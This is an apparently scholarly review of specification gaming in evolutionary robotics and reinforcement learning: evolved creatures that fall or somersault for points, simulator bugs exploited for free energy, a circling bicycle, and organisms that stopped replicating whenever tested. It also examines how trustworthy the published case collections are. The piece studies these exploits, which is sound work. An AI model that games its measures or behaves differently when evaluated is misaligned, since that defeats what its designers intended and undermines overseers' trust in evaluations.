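
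Other controllers in the same experiment chose between simple behaviours that had evolved beforehand, such as avoiding obstacles or stopping. Robots using the more successful version explored until their energy was dangerously low, then drove to the light and stayed until fully charged. These controllers averaged 6,442 points, and the best type of direct controller averaged 6,044. The gap is only about 6 per cent, so the fitness function put little pressure on robots to move away from the charger. Godzik and colleagues do not give separate scores for the robots that hovered near it and those that did not.

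The successful robots also spun on the charger. Godzik and colleagues had evolved the "stop" behaviour by minimising the speed of the robot's centre, and every resulting version rotated rapidly on the spot. The robots used this behaviour while recharging, then drove off once their batteries were more than 90 per cent full. The spinning was harmless here because it earned no points and did not prevent them from leaving.

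An earlier stage of the same work did produce an exploit. To evolve obstacle avoidance, Godzik and colleagues scored the simulated Khepera by speed and straightness and ended the trial if it hit anything. In half of the first runs with controllers that chose between set movements, the robot avoided every obstacle by rocking forward and backward at full speed. The simulator had no inertia, so the robot lost no speed when it reversed. The team removed the loophole by counting only forward motion, which is why the later recharging experiment used forward speed.

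*Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots* (2023) describes simulated robots that learned not by evolution but by reinforcement learning, in which a single learner adjusts its behaviour to raise a numerical reward. The robots were rewarded for keeping their energy needs in balance, and their arena contained stations that recharged them at different rates. A robot that used energy slowly spent more of its time near the weakest station, which was sufficient for it and unlikely to overcharge it. A robot that used energy quickly learned to stay inside the strongest station, because that best kept its needs in balance. Staying at the charger was the intended behaviour, since the robot had no other work to do.

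## Reports from simulated creatures that fell, towered and vibrated

Godzik and colleagues' simulated Khepera, which rocked back and forth instead of exploring, had a fixed body, so evolution could change only how it moved. Other researchers have evolved the body together with the controller. A body of the right shape can then earn points even if its controller does almost nothing. Simulation is also harder, because the simulator has to calculate the motion of bodies that nobody designed or tested.

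The best-known cases appear in the collection by Lehman and colleagues. Its co-authors include Karl Sims, Peter Krčah and Nick Cheney, who ran three of the experiments, and Kenneth Stanley, who proposed the video game in the fourth.

### Creatures that fell over

In 1994 Sims evolved creatures made of rigid blocks, with a neural network that applied forces at the joints. He wanted them to move across simulated land under their own power, using limbs or wriggling like a snake. He scored each creature by its average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. His early runs instead produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Some also somersaulted, which kept them moving forward for longer.

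A tall body starts with potential energy that its muscles did not supply. If its centre of gravity drops by a height *h*, gravity does work *mgh*. If all of that work became kinetic energy, ½*mv*² would equal *mgh*, and the body would reach a speed of *v* = √(2*gh*). A drop of 1 metre gives 4.4 metres per second. The mass cancels, so a heavy creature gains as much speed as a light one from the same drop. Quadrupling the drop doubles the speed.

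Sims's measure, however, counted only movement along the ground and averaged it over ten seconds. If a creature shaped like a uniform pole of height *L* tips over without its foot slipping, its centre moves forward fastest when the pole leans about 48 degrees from the vertical. The forward speed is then √(*gL*)/3, or about 1.5 metres per second for a 2-metre pole. By the time the pole lands, its centre is moving straight down. The centre comes to rest *L*/2 horizontally from where it started, so its average speed over ten seconds is 0.1 metres per second for a 2-metre pole and 0.5 for a 10-metre one. Tumbling through another half turn would move the centre a further *L* and triple the score, though the creature would need some muscle power to get over the top.

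A creature that doubled its height could double its score with no improvement in its controller. Size helped less with walking than with falling, which doesn't require muscle strength. Sims made muscle strength proportional to the cross-section of the blocks, while their mass grew with their volume, so large creatures were weak for their weight.

Sims closed the loophole by letting every creature collapse before measuring its speed. He first ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of gravity reached a stable minimum height. Without friction, splayed legs slide apart and a leaning body cannot prop itself up. A broad, stable block would still have kept its height, but it could have fallen during the trial only by pushing itself over. With this procedure, Sims obtained creatures that crawled, hobbled, hopped or pulled themselves along like inchworms.

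Sims's swimming measure used the creature's greatest distance from its starting point, so that it would earn little by circling as Mondada and Floreano's Kheperas did. He also gave extra weight to speed late in the trial, so that a single push at the start would not earn a high score. The same weighting on land would have lowered the scores of the falling creatures, which did most of their moving early.

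### Jumpers that stayed on the ground

*Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots* (Krčah, 2008) proposed a method for evolving bodies and neural networks together, starting with minimal structures and gradually adding to them. Krčah also tried to breed creatures that jumped as high as possible, using a different simulator from Sims's. Lehman and colleagues report that he first measured jumps by the greatest height the creature's centre of gravity reached. Selecting for this height produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, but it occasionally produced a tall tower that scored well without moving.

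A uniform tower taller than 29 cm has a higher centre than a 15 cm creature reaches with a 7 cm jump. The creature's centre starts at roughly 7.5 cm and rises to about 14.5 cm. To jump that high, it has to leave the ground at about 1.2 metres per second, which takes well-timed muscle forces, while the tower only has to stay standing. If Krčah also began these runs with minimal bodies, evolution could have produced a plain stack of blocks early on.

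Krčah then changed the measure to the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. A static tower now scored nothing, because its lowest block never left the floor. In the next experiments, some creatures were extremely tall and appeared to jump nearly ten times as high as before. When Krčah watched them, he found that they were falling rather than jumping. Each had a few large blocks at the top of a long, thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, so the foot swung up into the air.

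The energy for this also came from height. Suppose the head has mass *M* and sits on a pole of length *L*. When the creature has turned upside down, the middle of the pole is as high as before, but the head has dropped by *L* and released energy *MgL*. Turning over therefore requires no net energy from the muscles, which need only start the rotation. The foot can rise by up to *L*. If Lehman and colleagues' "nearly tenfold" refers to the earlier 7 cm jumps, a pole of about 70 cm would be enough to explain it.

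Krčah chose the lowest block because in a jump even the lowest part of the body leaves the ground. But his measure kept following that block after it had become the highest. The table below compares his two measures with a third, which takes the height of the lowest block at each moment and records the greatest value. All the body sizes except the jumper's are illustrative.

| Creature | Greatest height of the centre of gravity (cm) | Greatest height of the block that began lowest (cm) | Greatest clearance under the whole body (cm) |
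|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cm creature that jumps 7 cm | 14.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Static 70 cm tower | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 cm pole with a heavy head that somersaults | more than 35 | up to 70 | close to 0 |

Only the third measure ranks the jumper first. Sims had scored his jumpers by the greatest height reached by the creature's lowest part, which is equivalent to the third measure if the computer identifies the lowest part again at every step. Lehman and colleagues do not say whether Krčah tried anything similar.

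The scores were also a misleading measure of progress. A tenfold improvement looked like a success until Krčah watched the creatures move and saw the exploit within a few seconds.

### Swimmers and jumpers with free energy

The falling creatures, the towers and the somersaulting poles would keep their scores in a simulator with perfect physics, but some of Sims's other creatures would not. His jumpers exploited an error in the code that handled collisions. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, the simulator threw it into the air. The creature did clear the simulated ground, so it would have scored high even on the measure in the last column of the table, and Sims had to correct the collision code.

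Sims evolved creatures to swim through simulated water and scored them by speed. Some exploited an error in the simulator by twitching small body parts very quickly, which let them swim at unrealistic speeds. Lehman and colleagues trace this to the simulator's use of the Euler method, the simplest way to calculate motion in small time steps. At each step, the computer uses the current speed to calculate the change in position and the current acceleration to calculate the change in speed, treating both as constant until the next step. This works well for slow movements, but a quickly twitching limb may reverse its acceleration before the step ends.

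For a limb swinging on an ideal spring, the Euler method multiplies the energy by 1 + (2π*fh*)² at every step, where *f* is the number of swings per second and *h* is the time step in seconds. The true energy is constant. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a limb that swings once per second gains about 48 per cent more energy in one swing, while a limb that swings ten times per second ends a single swing with about 28 times the energy it had at the start. Drag from the simulated water would absorb some of this energy, but the example shows why rapid twitching worked so much better than slow paddling.

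Sims's finished simulator used a more accurate method, which estimated the error at each step and adjusted the step length to suit. His swimmers then evolved paddles, flippers and wagging tails, and some wound through the water like snakes. He did not need to change the fitness function, because speed was a reasonable measure of swimming once the simulator calculated it correctly.

### Small soft robots that vibrated

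Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013), in *Unshackling Evolution*, evolved soft robots made of several materials, partly because most earlier work, including Sims's, had used rigid parts. They divided each robot's body into small cells and aimed to evolve locomotion across the ground. Evolution produced bodies of only a few cells, which vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor. Lehman and colleagues, who describe this exploit, do not give the fitness formula, but it evidently rewarded travel.

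The cause was a rule for saving computing time. A simulator can run faster by taking longer time steps, but long steps make some bodies unstable. Cheney's simulator estimated this risk from the number of cells and took longer steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution could therefore lengthen the time step by removing cells.

The simulator checked for contact with the ground only at the end of each step, so a falling cell could sink into the floor before the simulator detected the overlap and pushed it back up. A cell moving at 1 metre per second could sink up to 0.1 mm during a step of 0.0001 seconds, or up to 1 mm during a step of 0.001 seconds.

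That push was the source of the free energy. A real floor slows a falling object from the moment of contact, and the rebound returns only energy the object already had. In the simulator, the cell reached its full depth without slowing and then received the push. If the push grows in proportion to depth, as it does in many simulators, the energy it can add grows with the square of the depth. A time step ten times as long could then supply up to a hundred times as much energy. The robot vibrated because it kept bouncing, sinking into the floor and being pushed out again. Presumably some unevenness in its shape or movement turned part of the bouncing into forward drift.

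Cheney and colleagues recalculated the time step to reduce how far cells could sink into the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot, and increased the damping on contact with the ground, which absorbed some of the energy robots gained from the simulation error. Only the new time step dealt directly with cells passing through the floor undetected. Sims had guarded against the same error in his finished simulator, which went back and took a shorter step if two parts overlapped too deeply.

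### Robots that walked up walls

The fourth case comes from *NeuroEvolving Robotic Operatives* (NERO), a 2005 video game in which the player trains a team of simulated robots while their neural networks evolve. Players could put walls around the robots to teach them to get around obstacles. According to Lehman and colleagues, during development the robots consistently evolved a wiggle that carried them straight up the walls.

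Lehman and colleagues do not say what score was in use at the time, but any score for reaching a place on the far side of a wall would have favoured the wiggle, because going over a wall is usually shorter than going round it. The fault was in Torque, the ready-made game engine that calculated the robots' movements. After the developers prevented the climbing, the robots walked round the walls. If a player had changed the rewards instead, the fault would have remained, and climbing would still have given robots a shorter route to most places.

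Torque was a widely used product, so buying a simulator instead of writing one does not protect against flaws that evolution can exploit. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies* reviews attempts to repeat Sims's work on ordinary PCs and describes one in detail. It also highlights deficiencies in off-the-shelf physics engines and pitfalls in using them.

The four accounts are good evidence that these exploits happened but poor evidence of how often exploits happen. They come from people who worked on the projects, and most of the mechanisms are specific enough for others to reproduce. However, Lehman and colleagues don't say how many runs there were in any of the four cases. They write that the towers appeared "occasionally" and the wall-climbing "consistently", but these words can't be turned into rates. They also chose surprising stories, which leaves out experiments where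 nothing odd happened. They believe a mismatch between the measure and the intention is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises researchers, but they aren't estimating how common it is across all experiments.

### Random variation and minimal simulations

Sims, Cheney and the NERO developers corrected their simulators after seeing the exploits. Researchers can also add random noise to a simulation to prevent exploits that nobody has seen yet. An exploit that depends on an exact position or a precisely timed contact will then fail in some trials, which lowers its average score. Noise might have disrupted Sims's self-colliding jumpers, because they had to bring two corners together in a particular way.

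Noise is less promising against errors that always add energy. A small soft robot in Cheney's simulator would have sunk into the floor even with noisy sensors, because its size alone determined the long time step. Noise would have to vary the time step to make that exploit unreliable.

Jakobi's *Running Across the Reality Gap* describes a more systematic use of randomness, which he calls a minimal simulation. The designer models only the interactions between robot and environment that the intended behaviour needs, and models them simply. Everything else that a controller might depend on varies at random from trial to trial. The modelled interactions also vary, enough to cover the likely differences between the simulation and the real robot. Jakobi warns that if this variation is too large, no reliable controller will evolve.

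Jakobi tested the approach on a robot about 30 cm long with eight legs and sixteen motors. The robot had to wander about, turn away from objects within range of its infrared sensors and back away from anything it hit. An accurate simulation would need to calculate what happens when legs clash or the belly drags along the floor. He left most of this out because a robot that walks properly never gets into those situations.

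His simulator calculated the speed of each side of the robot by adding the movements of the four legs on that side, giving more weight to legs closer to the ground. In his example, two legs on one side push the robot forward with a weight of 0.8 each, while the other two swing back to their starting positions with a weight of 0.2 each. If each leg moves by 0.1, that side advances by 2 × 0.08 − 2 × 0.02 = 0.12. This is physically wrong, since a leg in the air cannot move a robot. But the rule gives the highest speed to a robot that presses its pushing legs down firmly and lifts its returning legs as high as it can, which is also a good way for a real robot to walk.

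The fitness function was equally specific. Each trial had four phases of five simulated seconds, in random order. With nothing in range, the robot earned the sum of the speeds of its two sides, so it had to walk straight ahead. With an object on one side, it earned the difference between the two speeds, so it had to turn on the spot, away from the object. After a collision, it earned points for walking backward. Jakobi subtracted a small penalty whenever the robot became unstable or dragged its belly. A Khepera could score well under V(1 − i) by turning on the spot, but here turning on the spot earned points only when there was an object on one side.

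Nearly every run produced reliable controllers within about 3,500 generations, which took about 14 hours on a workstation. The same trials on the robot would have taken more than 11 weeks. When Jakobi loaded the controllers into the real robot, it walked, turned away from objects and backed off after collisions, as he had intended. He gives no measurements of its performance because the robot had no sensors to record its leg positions. For some runs, an error in his program applied the stability penalty more or less at random, but the controllers from those runs also worked on the real robot.

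This result supports the idea that a simulator can be badly wrong about most movements, as long as none of the movements it gets wrong scores better than the intended behaviour. Cheney's simulator did not meet this condition, because the faulty vibration was a fast way to travel. Jakobi found that differences between the simulation and the eight-legged robot made the walk only a little jerkier or quicker. He therefore did not need to vary the simulated physics, so the robot is not evidence for random variation.

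Seth's homing experiment is better evidence that adding noise to a simulation helps, because only his controllers from noisy simulations worked well on real Khepera robots. But the noise there did not have to counteract a source of free energy like the one in Cheney's simulator.

### Trials on the real machine

Running a controller on hardware is the most direct test for a simulator fault, because a real robot cannot gain energy from a rounding error. Lee and colleagues evolved walking gaits for QuadraTot, a four-legged robot, in a simulator that another group had already used. They used HyperNEAT, a method that tends to produce controllers with regular, repeating patterns of connections. On the physical robot, the gaits performed better than any that researchers had previously recorded on it, so the best gaits did not depend heavily on simulator errors.

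If a group waits until controllers are finished to test them on real robots, the population may already have spent hundreds of generations improving an exploit. The group then has to correct the simulator and start again. Testing a few of the best controllers at intervals would reveal the problem sooner, but this is hard when the body also evolves, because someone has to build each new robot. Testing on hardware also doesn't fix a faulty fitness measure, because a real robot built like one of Sims's towers would still earn points by falling over.

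## Unexpected solutions on other robots, and which of them are failures

A Khepera can earn points under V(1 − i) by turning on the spot without doing anything useful, but in another experiment the same robot performed its task by turning on the spot.

### Rotation that served the task

Mondada and Floreano fitted a Khepera with a gripper and scattered ten white paper balls, each 38 mm across, over an arena the same size as in the homing experiment. They dropped the fitness terms for speed and walls, so the score was the number of balls the robot gripped. The network received only the proximity readings. Two of its outputs drove the wheels, and a third started a fixed routine in which the gripper came down, closed, rose above the robot and opened. Any ball it had caught then bounced back into the arena.

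The best robot drove backward, with its two-sensor side in front, until it detected something. It then turned on the spot until the sensors facing the gripper's opening detected the object, and started the gripping routine. Driving backward had been a handicap in the corridor, but it suited a robot with a gripper. The sensors could not detect anything beyond the ends of the gripper's arms, so a robot driving forward could not line up with a ball from a distance.

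Floreano and Urzelai (2000), in *Evolutionary Robots*, call the strategy unexpected and give another reason for the turning. The front sensors were too coarse to distinguish a ball from a wall, but turning moved the object across several neighbouring sensors, and their combined readings were enough to tell the two apart. If the object was a wall, the robot resumed driving backward, which was also a good way to cover the floor in that arena.

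The score still had loopholes. Each ball fell back into the arena, so a robot could in principle have earned points by catching the same one repeatedly. Gripping a wall wasted time but carried no other penalty, and robots did it, mostly in the early generations. The first gripper broke down several times because it lasted only 10,000 to 20,000 operations, about two days of continuous use. Mondada and Floreano had to protect the gripper by other means, since the fitness function did not penalize wear.

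Spinning also helped robots that Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved to drive towards a light. Each robot had two wheels and two light sensors. Watson and Ficici wanted to see whether evolution would produce Braitenberg's solution, in which each sensor drives the opposite wheel and the robot steers by small corrections. According to Lehman and colleagues, some robots drove backwards into the light, and others reached it by spinning in loops that tightened or widened as the brightness changed.

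The loops looked inefficient, but they still worked at motor speeds too high for Braitenberg's version to correct its course in time. The spinning robots also got stuck in corners less often and were less sensitive to differences between individual machines. Far more combinations of weights produced spinning than produced Braitenberg's steering, which made spinning easier for evolution to find. The same kind of advantage had favoured useless circling in the corridor.

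### A triangle seen through two patches

A robot can also do what its designer wanted by a method that works only in the environment where it evolved. In *Seeing the Light*, Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1994) evolved a robot to approach a white paper triangle and avoid a white paper rectangle on the same dark wall. Both shapes were 21 cm wide and 29.5 cm high. The robot was a cylinder that hung from a motorised frame, and a computer moved it as though it had two wheels. At 20 moments in each trial, the robot scored more the closer it was to the triangle, with a bonus for being very near, and lost points if it was that near the rectangle.

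A camera took pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, but the network received only three numbers from it. Each number was the average brightness, from 0 to 15, of 25 pixels within a circular patch of the picture. The size and position of the patches evolved along with the network. Harvey and colleagues began with robots that could already approach a single small target, and about 15 generations later some could reach the triangle from all four starting positions.

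The best controller used only two patches. The robot turned on the spot if both were dark, drove straight ahead if only patch 2 was bright, and turned again if both were bright. As the robot approached the rectangle, both patches became bright and it turned away, towards the triangle. The triangle also brightened patch 1 as it grew larger in the picture, but a slight turn darkened the patch again, and the robot carried on.

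The slope of the triangle's sides can explain how two brightness readings distinguish the shapes. Each side leans about 20 degrees from the vertical. Suppose one patch is directly above the other, by half the triangle's height. As the robot turns, the patches cross a leaning side about 5 cm apart on the wall, so for part of the turn one is bright and the other dark. They cross the rectangle's vertical side at the same time. The evolved patches may not have been exactly one above the other, but any suitable offset gives a similar cue.

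The robot could therefore tell these two shapes apart without any general ability to recognise triangles. A tilted rectangle might produce the same pattern of light and dark, and an upside-down triangle might not. Harvey and colleagues started the robot from many other places near the far wall and saw much the same behaviour, but do not report testing it with other shapes.

Other controllers evolved on the same equipment did break down. Some worked only in daylight, and others only at night under artificial light. Each controller's evaluation lasted about three minutes, too short for the daylight to change much, so selection could not favour robots that coped with both. In a simpler task with one small target, some controllers relied on other bright features of the room. When Harvey and colleagues moved the starting position or the target, these robots tended to chase reflected spots of light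 on the walls. But the best controller for the small target could follow a white cylinder that someone pushed around the arena, although it had evolved only with stationary targets.

Floreano and Urzelai's *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness* uses the two-patch robot to illustrate a general difficulty. Such solutions are simple and fast, which is an advantage on a robot, but they depend on regularities that an observer often cannot predict. Another example in the paper, from work by Lund and Miglino, is a robot that used a few turns and the layout of long and short walls to find a hidden location as reliably as rats do. It needed no map, but the same turns could lead elsewhere in a room of a different shape.

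Adding noise or varying the environment during evolution can help, but only if the experimenter already knows what might change. Floreano and Urzelai instead evolved rules by which the network adjusts its own connection weights. The weights start at random values in every trial and change ten times a second while the robot moves, so a controller can rely less on inherited settings. Floreano and Urzelai report that these controllers coped better with unforeseen changes, including a move to a different type of robot.

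Their main task also sensibly guarded against parking. A Khepera robot had to drive over a black area to switch on a lamp, then stay on the grey area beneath the lamp. The fitness function counted only time spent on the grey area with the lamp on, so a robot that parked there from the start scored zero.

Evolution can also exploit accidental regularities in hardware. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one, and after 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. Lehman and colleagues report that it worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and depended on peculiarities of that chip. When Thompson disabled parts with no connection to the main circuit, performance fell, apparently because those parts had affected the circuit electromagnetically.

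### Walking without feet and gripping with a disabled gripper

Lehman and colleagues describe two robots that did something their designers had thought impossible. Both came from MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that collects many different solutions instead of just one. The experimenter chooses some features of behaviour, and the algorithm searches for the best performer at each combination of them.

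In 2015, Cully and colleagues evolved a large collection of simulated gaits for a six-legged robot, so that if a leg or motor broke, the robot could try a few of them and find one that still worked, which took it under two minutes. They classified the gaits by the fraction of time each foot touched the ground and measured performance by speed. They expected to find no gait in which all six feet touched the ground 0 per cent of the time, but the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The measurement excluded the first few tenths of a second, which gave the robot time to turn over.

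Ecarlat and colleagues wanted a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. In a follow-up experiment, they disabled the gripper so it could not open or close, and expected the arm only to push the box clumsily. MAP-Elites found movements that swept the closed gripper into the box hard enough to force the fingers apart. The fingers then held the box firmly, so the arm could carry it to a wide range of positions.

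Lehman and colleagues class the elbow walk as a valid solution and the forced grip as "unintended debugging", their category for behaviour that exploits faults in software or hardware. Both robots fully met their measures, but the restrictions had different purposes. Cully's team wanted a variety of gaits, and one that uses none of the robot's six feet adds to it. Ecarlat's team had disabled the gripper to see what the arm could do without grasping, and the forced grip defeated that purpose. The same movement would have been welcome if the gripper had broken by accident in a factory.

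In an earlier experiment, Moriarty and Miikkulainen (1996) evolved networks to move a simulated arm to a target in mid-air. After a change to the simulator, evolution still succeeded but took five times as long. The score did not show a fault, but when they watched the arm, they found that its main motor no longer worked. The arm slowly bent its elbow away from the target and then whipped it back so that inertia turned the whole robot, repeating this until it reached the target.

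### The same loopholes with a different optimiser

Two well-known stories from reinforcement learning closely resemble the evolved exploits. In one, a Lego Mindstorms robot rewarded for staying on a path is said to have shuttled back and forth along a straight stretch. People usually retell the story briefly and without the reward formula, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.

A simple version of the reward shows why shuttling would score well. Suppose the robot earns one point for every step on the path, and a trial lasts 100 steps. A robot that shuttles on a straight stretch earns 100. A robot that follows the path meets a bend after every 20 steps, or four bends in a trial. If it has a one-in-ten chance of losing the path for good at each bend, it earns about 82 on average. Even a perfect path-follower would only tie with the shuttling robot. Rewarding new ground covered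 along the path instead would remove the tie. Godzik and colleagues had stopped their simulated Khepera from rocking back and forth by making a similar change to the measure.

The other story concerns a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained it to balance while steering to a goal 1,000 metres away. They used shaping, which guides a learner towards a difficult task through easier stages or extra rewards. According to a frequently retold account, the bicycle at first earned a reward for getting closer to the goal and lost nothing for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles.

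The arithmetic again supports the story. Suppose the bicycle earns one point per metre of approach and rides in a circle 20 metres across, far from the goal. On each lap it gets 20 metres closer and then 20 metres further away, so it earns 20 points. After 50 laps it has 1,000 points, as many as it would earn by riding straight to a goal 1,000 metres away, and it can keep circling to earn more. If it also lost one point per metre of retreat, each lap would earn zero points overall.

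Circling may not be the highest-scoring behaviour even under the faulty reward. A straight ride yields about three times as much reward per metre, and many learning methods give less weight to rewards far in the future. But circling requires only balance and a steady lean, while riding to the goal also requires steering in the right direction.

The choice of optimiser still affects which loophole appears first. The genetic algorithm in the Khepera experiments compared whole trials, whereas Randløv and Alstrøm's method, Sarsa(λ), updated its estimates of future reward after each action. But those 50 laps would earn 1,000 points whether the controller was evolved, learned or written by a programmer, so replacing the optimiser would not close the loophole. Penalising retreat would close it under any optimiser.

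### Would the designer accept it, and would it survive a change?

To separate exploits from welcome surprises, it helps to ask whether the designer, after watching the behaviour, would accept it as a way of doing the task, and whether the robot would still behave that way, with the same result, if the setting changed. The table gives both answers for the cases above. Where nobody tested a change in setting, the second answer is a judgement based on how the behaviour works.

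| Behaviour | Would the designer accept it? | Would it survive a change of setting? |
|---|---|---|
| Khepera that turned to pick up balls | yes | probably, with fewer balls; doubtful with a different gripper |
| Robots that spun towards a light | yes | yes, at higher speeds and on other robots |
| Robot that found a hidden place by the walls | yes | doubtful in a room of another shape |
| Two-patch robot that approached the triangle | yes | yes from new starting points; doubtful with new shapes |
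| Controllers that worked only by day or only at night | yes, in the right light | no |
| Robots that chased spots of light | yes, until the target or start moved | no |
| Robot that followed the moving cylinder | yes | yes, with several kinds of target |
| Khepera that switched on the lamp and stayed under it | yes | yes, according to tests on another type of robot |
| Thompson's circuit | yes | no, not even a change of temperature |
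| Six-legged robot that walked on its elbows | yes, as one gait among many | uncertain on rough ground or real elbows |
| Arm that forced its gripper open | no, in an experiment on moving a box without grasping | only if the fingers give way without breaking |
| Arm that whipped its elbow | no, except as an emergency measure | only if the base can still turn freely |
| Mindstorms robot that shuttled | no | yes, on any path with a long enough straight stretch |
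| Bicycle that circled | no | yes, on any open ground |

Whether a solution does what its designer wanted is separate from whether it works elsewhere. Thompson's circuit did exactly what he wanted, but only in one laboratory. The circling bicycle and the tall creature that falls over are exploits, yet the bicycle could circle almost anywhere and the creature will fall wherever there is gravity. Robustness makes an exploit worse, because moving the robot to a new place will not expose it.

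A designer who rejects an unexpected behaviour has to change the fitness function, or the simulator if an error in its physics made the behaviour possible. If the behaviour is acceptable but fragile, the fitness function may be fine and the trials too uniform. To deal with the daylight problem, Harvey and colleagues screened the equipment and planned to vary the lighting within each trial so that robots would have to cope with the variation.

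The designer can usually answer the question about acceptance by watching the robot. Watching helps much less with the question about survival, because a two-patch robot driving to a triangle looks the same as one that recognises triangles. Harvey and colleagues found out how their controllers worked by tracing the active connections in the networks.

This analysis showed that the controller that followed the moving cylinder depended on random noise, which nobody would have thought to test for. A software error had turned off the touch sensors, and one of their inputs was feeding the network random values between 0 and 0.25. The network used these values in the loops that turned the robot on the spot until it saw the target. The robot had worked from new starting points and with smaller or differently shaped targets, but repairing the touch sensors might have stopped it from searching properly.

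## How far the collections of cases can be trusted

Most of the detail about Sims's falling creatures, Krčah's towers and the wall-climbing video-game robots comes from the collection by Lehman and colleagues. The same cases appear in a public list kept by Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, and in articles based on that list. How much we can conclude from the cases depends on who first reported them, who selected them and what changed in the retelling.

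### A call for anecdotes

Lehman, Clune and Misevic, who organised the collection, sent a call for stories to mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution, a field that includes evolved software and simulated organisms as well as robots. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, covering the work of more than 50 researchers. They made everyone behind a chosen submission a co-author, including Sims, Krčah and Cheney.

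Some of these accounts describe work more than twenty years old, and people remember how a bug worked better than how many runs it affected. A few cases don't depend on memory alone, because Lehman and colleagues link to videos of Sims's falling creatures and Krčah's somersaulting poles, and print a sequence of pictures of the vibrating soft robots.

Some of the stories in the collection are not first-hand. Adrian Thompson's temperature-sensitive circuit appears only as a comparison with another researcher's result, and Thompson is not a co-author. In another experiment, robots competing for food signalled with blue lights, and some that had found the food hid their light by driving behind the food. The collection's source for that detail is a personal communication.

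The organisers read the anecdotes before grouping them into four categories: misspecified fitness functions, unintended debugging, exceeded experimenter expectations, and convergence with biology. Most of the exploits fall under the first two, which together contain eleven titled stories, some with several cases. Only four of the eleven concern robots or simulated bodies. The others include a lens system with one lens over 20 metres thick, and digital organisms that stopped replicating whenever they were being tested.

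Before 2018, most such stories spread by word of mouth, often as comic relief in talks. Lehman and colleagues explain that an exploit usually prevents an experiment from answering its question, so researchers treat it as a distraction, fix the bug and carry on. Surprise is also subjective and fits badly into the objective style of a scientific paper. A one-off odd result may remain only as a single data point.

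### Krakovna's list and its copies

Krakovna published her list in April 2018 with about 30 examples, which she had merged from several older lists. Readers can submit more through an online form. Krakovna edits the summaries and decides which behaviours count as specification gaming; they must clearly be hacks rather than just poor solutions. She had spent around ten hours on the list by the time it had about 50 entries. That is some 12 minutes per entry, which is hardly enough to check a summary against the original paper.

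By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples. The list is a live spreadsheet, so later counts depend on copies other people have made. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy with entries up to 2021, contains 62. A later copy, misleadingly titled *Goal Misgeneralisation*, has entries up to 2023 and contains 69. The live list may have grown since. Its length partly reflects publicity. According to a comment under *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that announced the list, a number of new submissions came in "as a result of the recent attention".

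The 62-entry copy has 25 entries from evolution, ten of which involve a robot or a simulated body. The 69-entry copy adds nine entries, six about language models and none from evolution, and omits two of the older ones. One of the omitted entries described a Roomba vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on its back. The earlier copy cites a tweet for this story.

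The list *Specification Gaming Examples* does little to confirm the 2018 collection independently. It cites the collection for 14 of its 25 evolutionary entries. Three more, Thompson's circuit and two exploits in the Atari game Qbert, also appear in the collection. Of the remaining eight, three cite papers and five cite a video, a blog or a forum comment.

The two collections also classify some cases differently. Lehman and colleagues present Thompson's circuit as a valid solution that exceeded expectations, whereas Krakovna's list includes it as specification gaming. A count of the list's entries therefore includes some behaviour that the 2018 collection treats as a success.

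### Missing successes and missing failures

Both collections make exploits look more common than they are, since neither counts the experiments without one. The 2018 collection also includes only about a third of what its organisers received, and they call it a "greatest hits" collection.

Research papers have the opposite bias. *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2008) surveys work in the field, with an emphasis on real robots. The surveyed papers generally report that evolution succeeded, and Nelson and colleagues add that most attempts that failed to produce working controllers "will likely not have been published". Someone who read only those papers would conclude that fitness functions seldom go wrong.

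Nelson and colleagues also observe that researchers formulate the most widely used kinds of fitness function by trial and error. Each rejected formula may have produced an exploit that nobody wrote down. For example, if Mondada and Floreano's overview had left out one paragraph about the circling Kheperas, only the corrected formula would be on record.

Some unpublished failures are not exploits, however. In a hard task, every controller in the first generation may score zero. Selection then cannot favour one controller over another, and the robots never learn any behaviour, wanted or unwanted.

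Because of these biases, the collections can't be used to estimate how often exploits occur. If a collection receives ten cases from 1,000 experiments, there may have been 20 exploits, of which half were reported, or 200, of which one in twenty was reported. Rates have to come from researchers who count the exploits in their own runs, as Godzik and colleagues did for the simulated Khepera that rocked back and forth.

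The collections are more useful for claims that need only a few sound examples. Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer (2021) cite the 2018 collection in *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms* when they warn that the choice of objective function can bias the search. A few well-documented cases support that warning, even if such cases are rare.

### Mushrooms, deleted files and a bicycle

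One case changed at each retelling. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, who all co-authored the 2018 collection, were studying whether neural networks forget old knowledge when they learn something new. Their simulated agents met a series of objects and had to learn from reward and punishment which ones were safe to eat. Food and poison always alternated, so networks evolved that ignored the objects and reversed their last result. The team solved the problem by randomising the order.

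*Specification Gaming Examples* describes the agents as networks that classify edible and poisonous mushrooms without learning any features of "the input images". Lehman and colleagues do not mention images. They use a mushroom as an example of a poisonous object, and compare the networks to a blind person who identifies poisonous mushrooms by colour. Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed The System* (2018) adds that the model was unreliable "in the real world", but Lehman and colleagues report no use outside the experiment. The 69-entry copy of *Specification Gaming Examples* does not include this entry.

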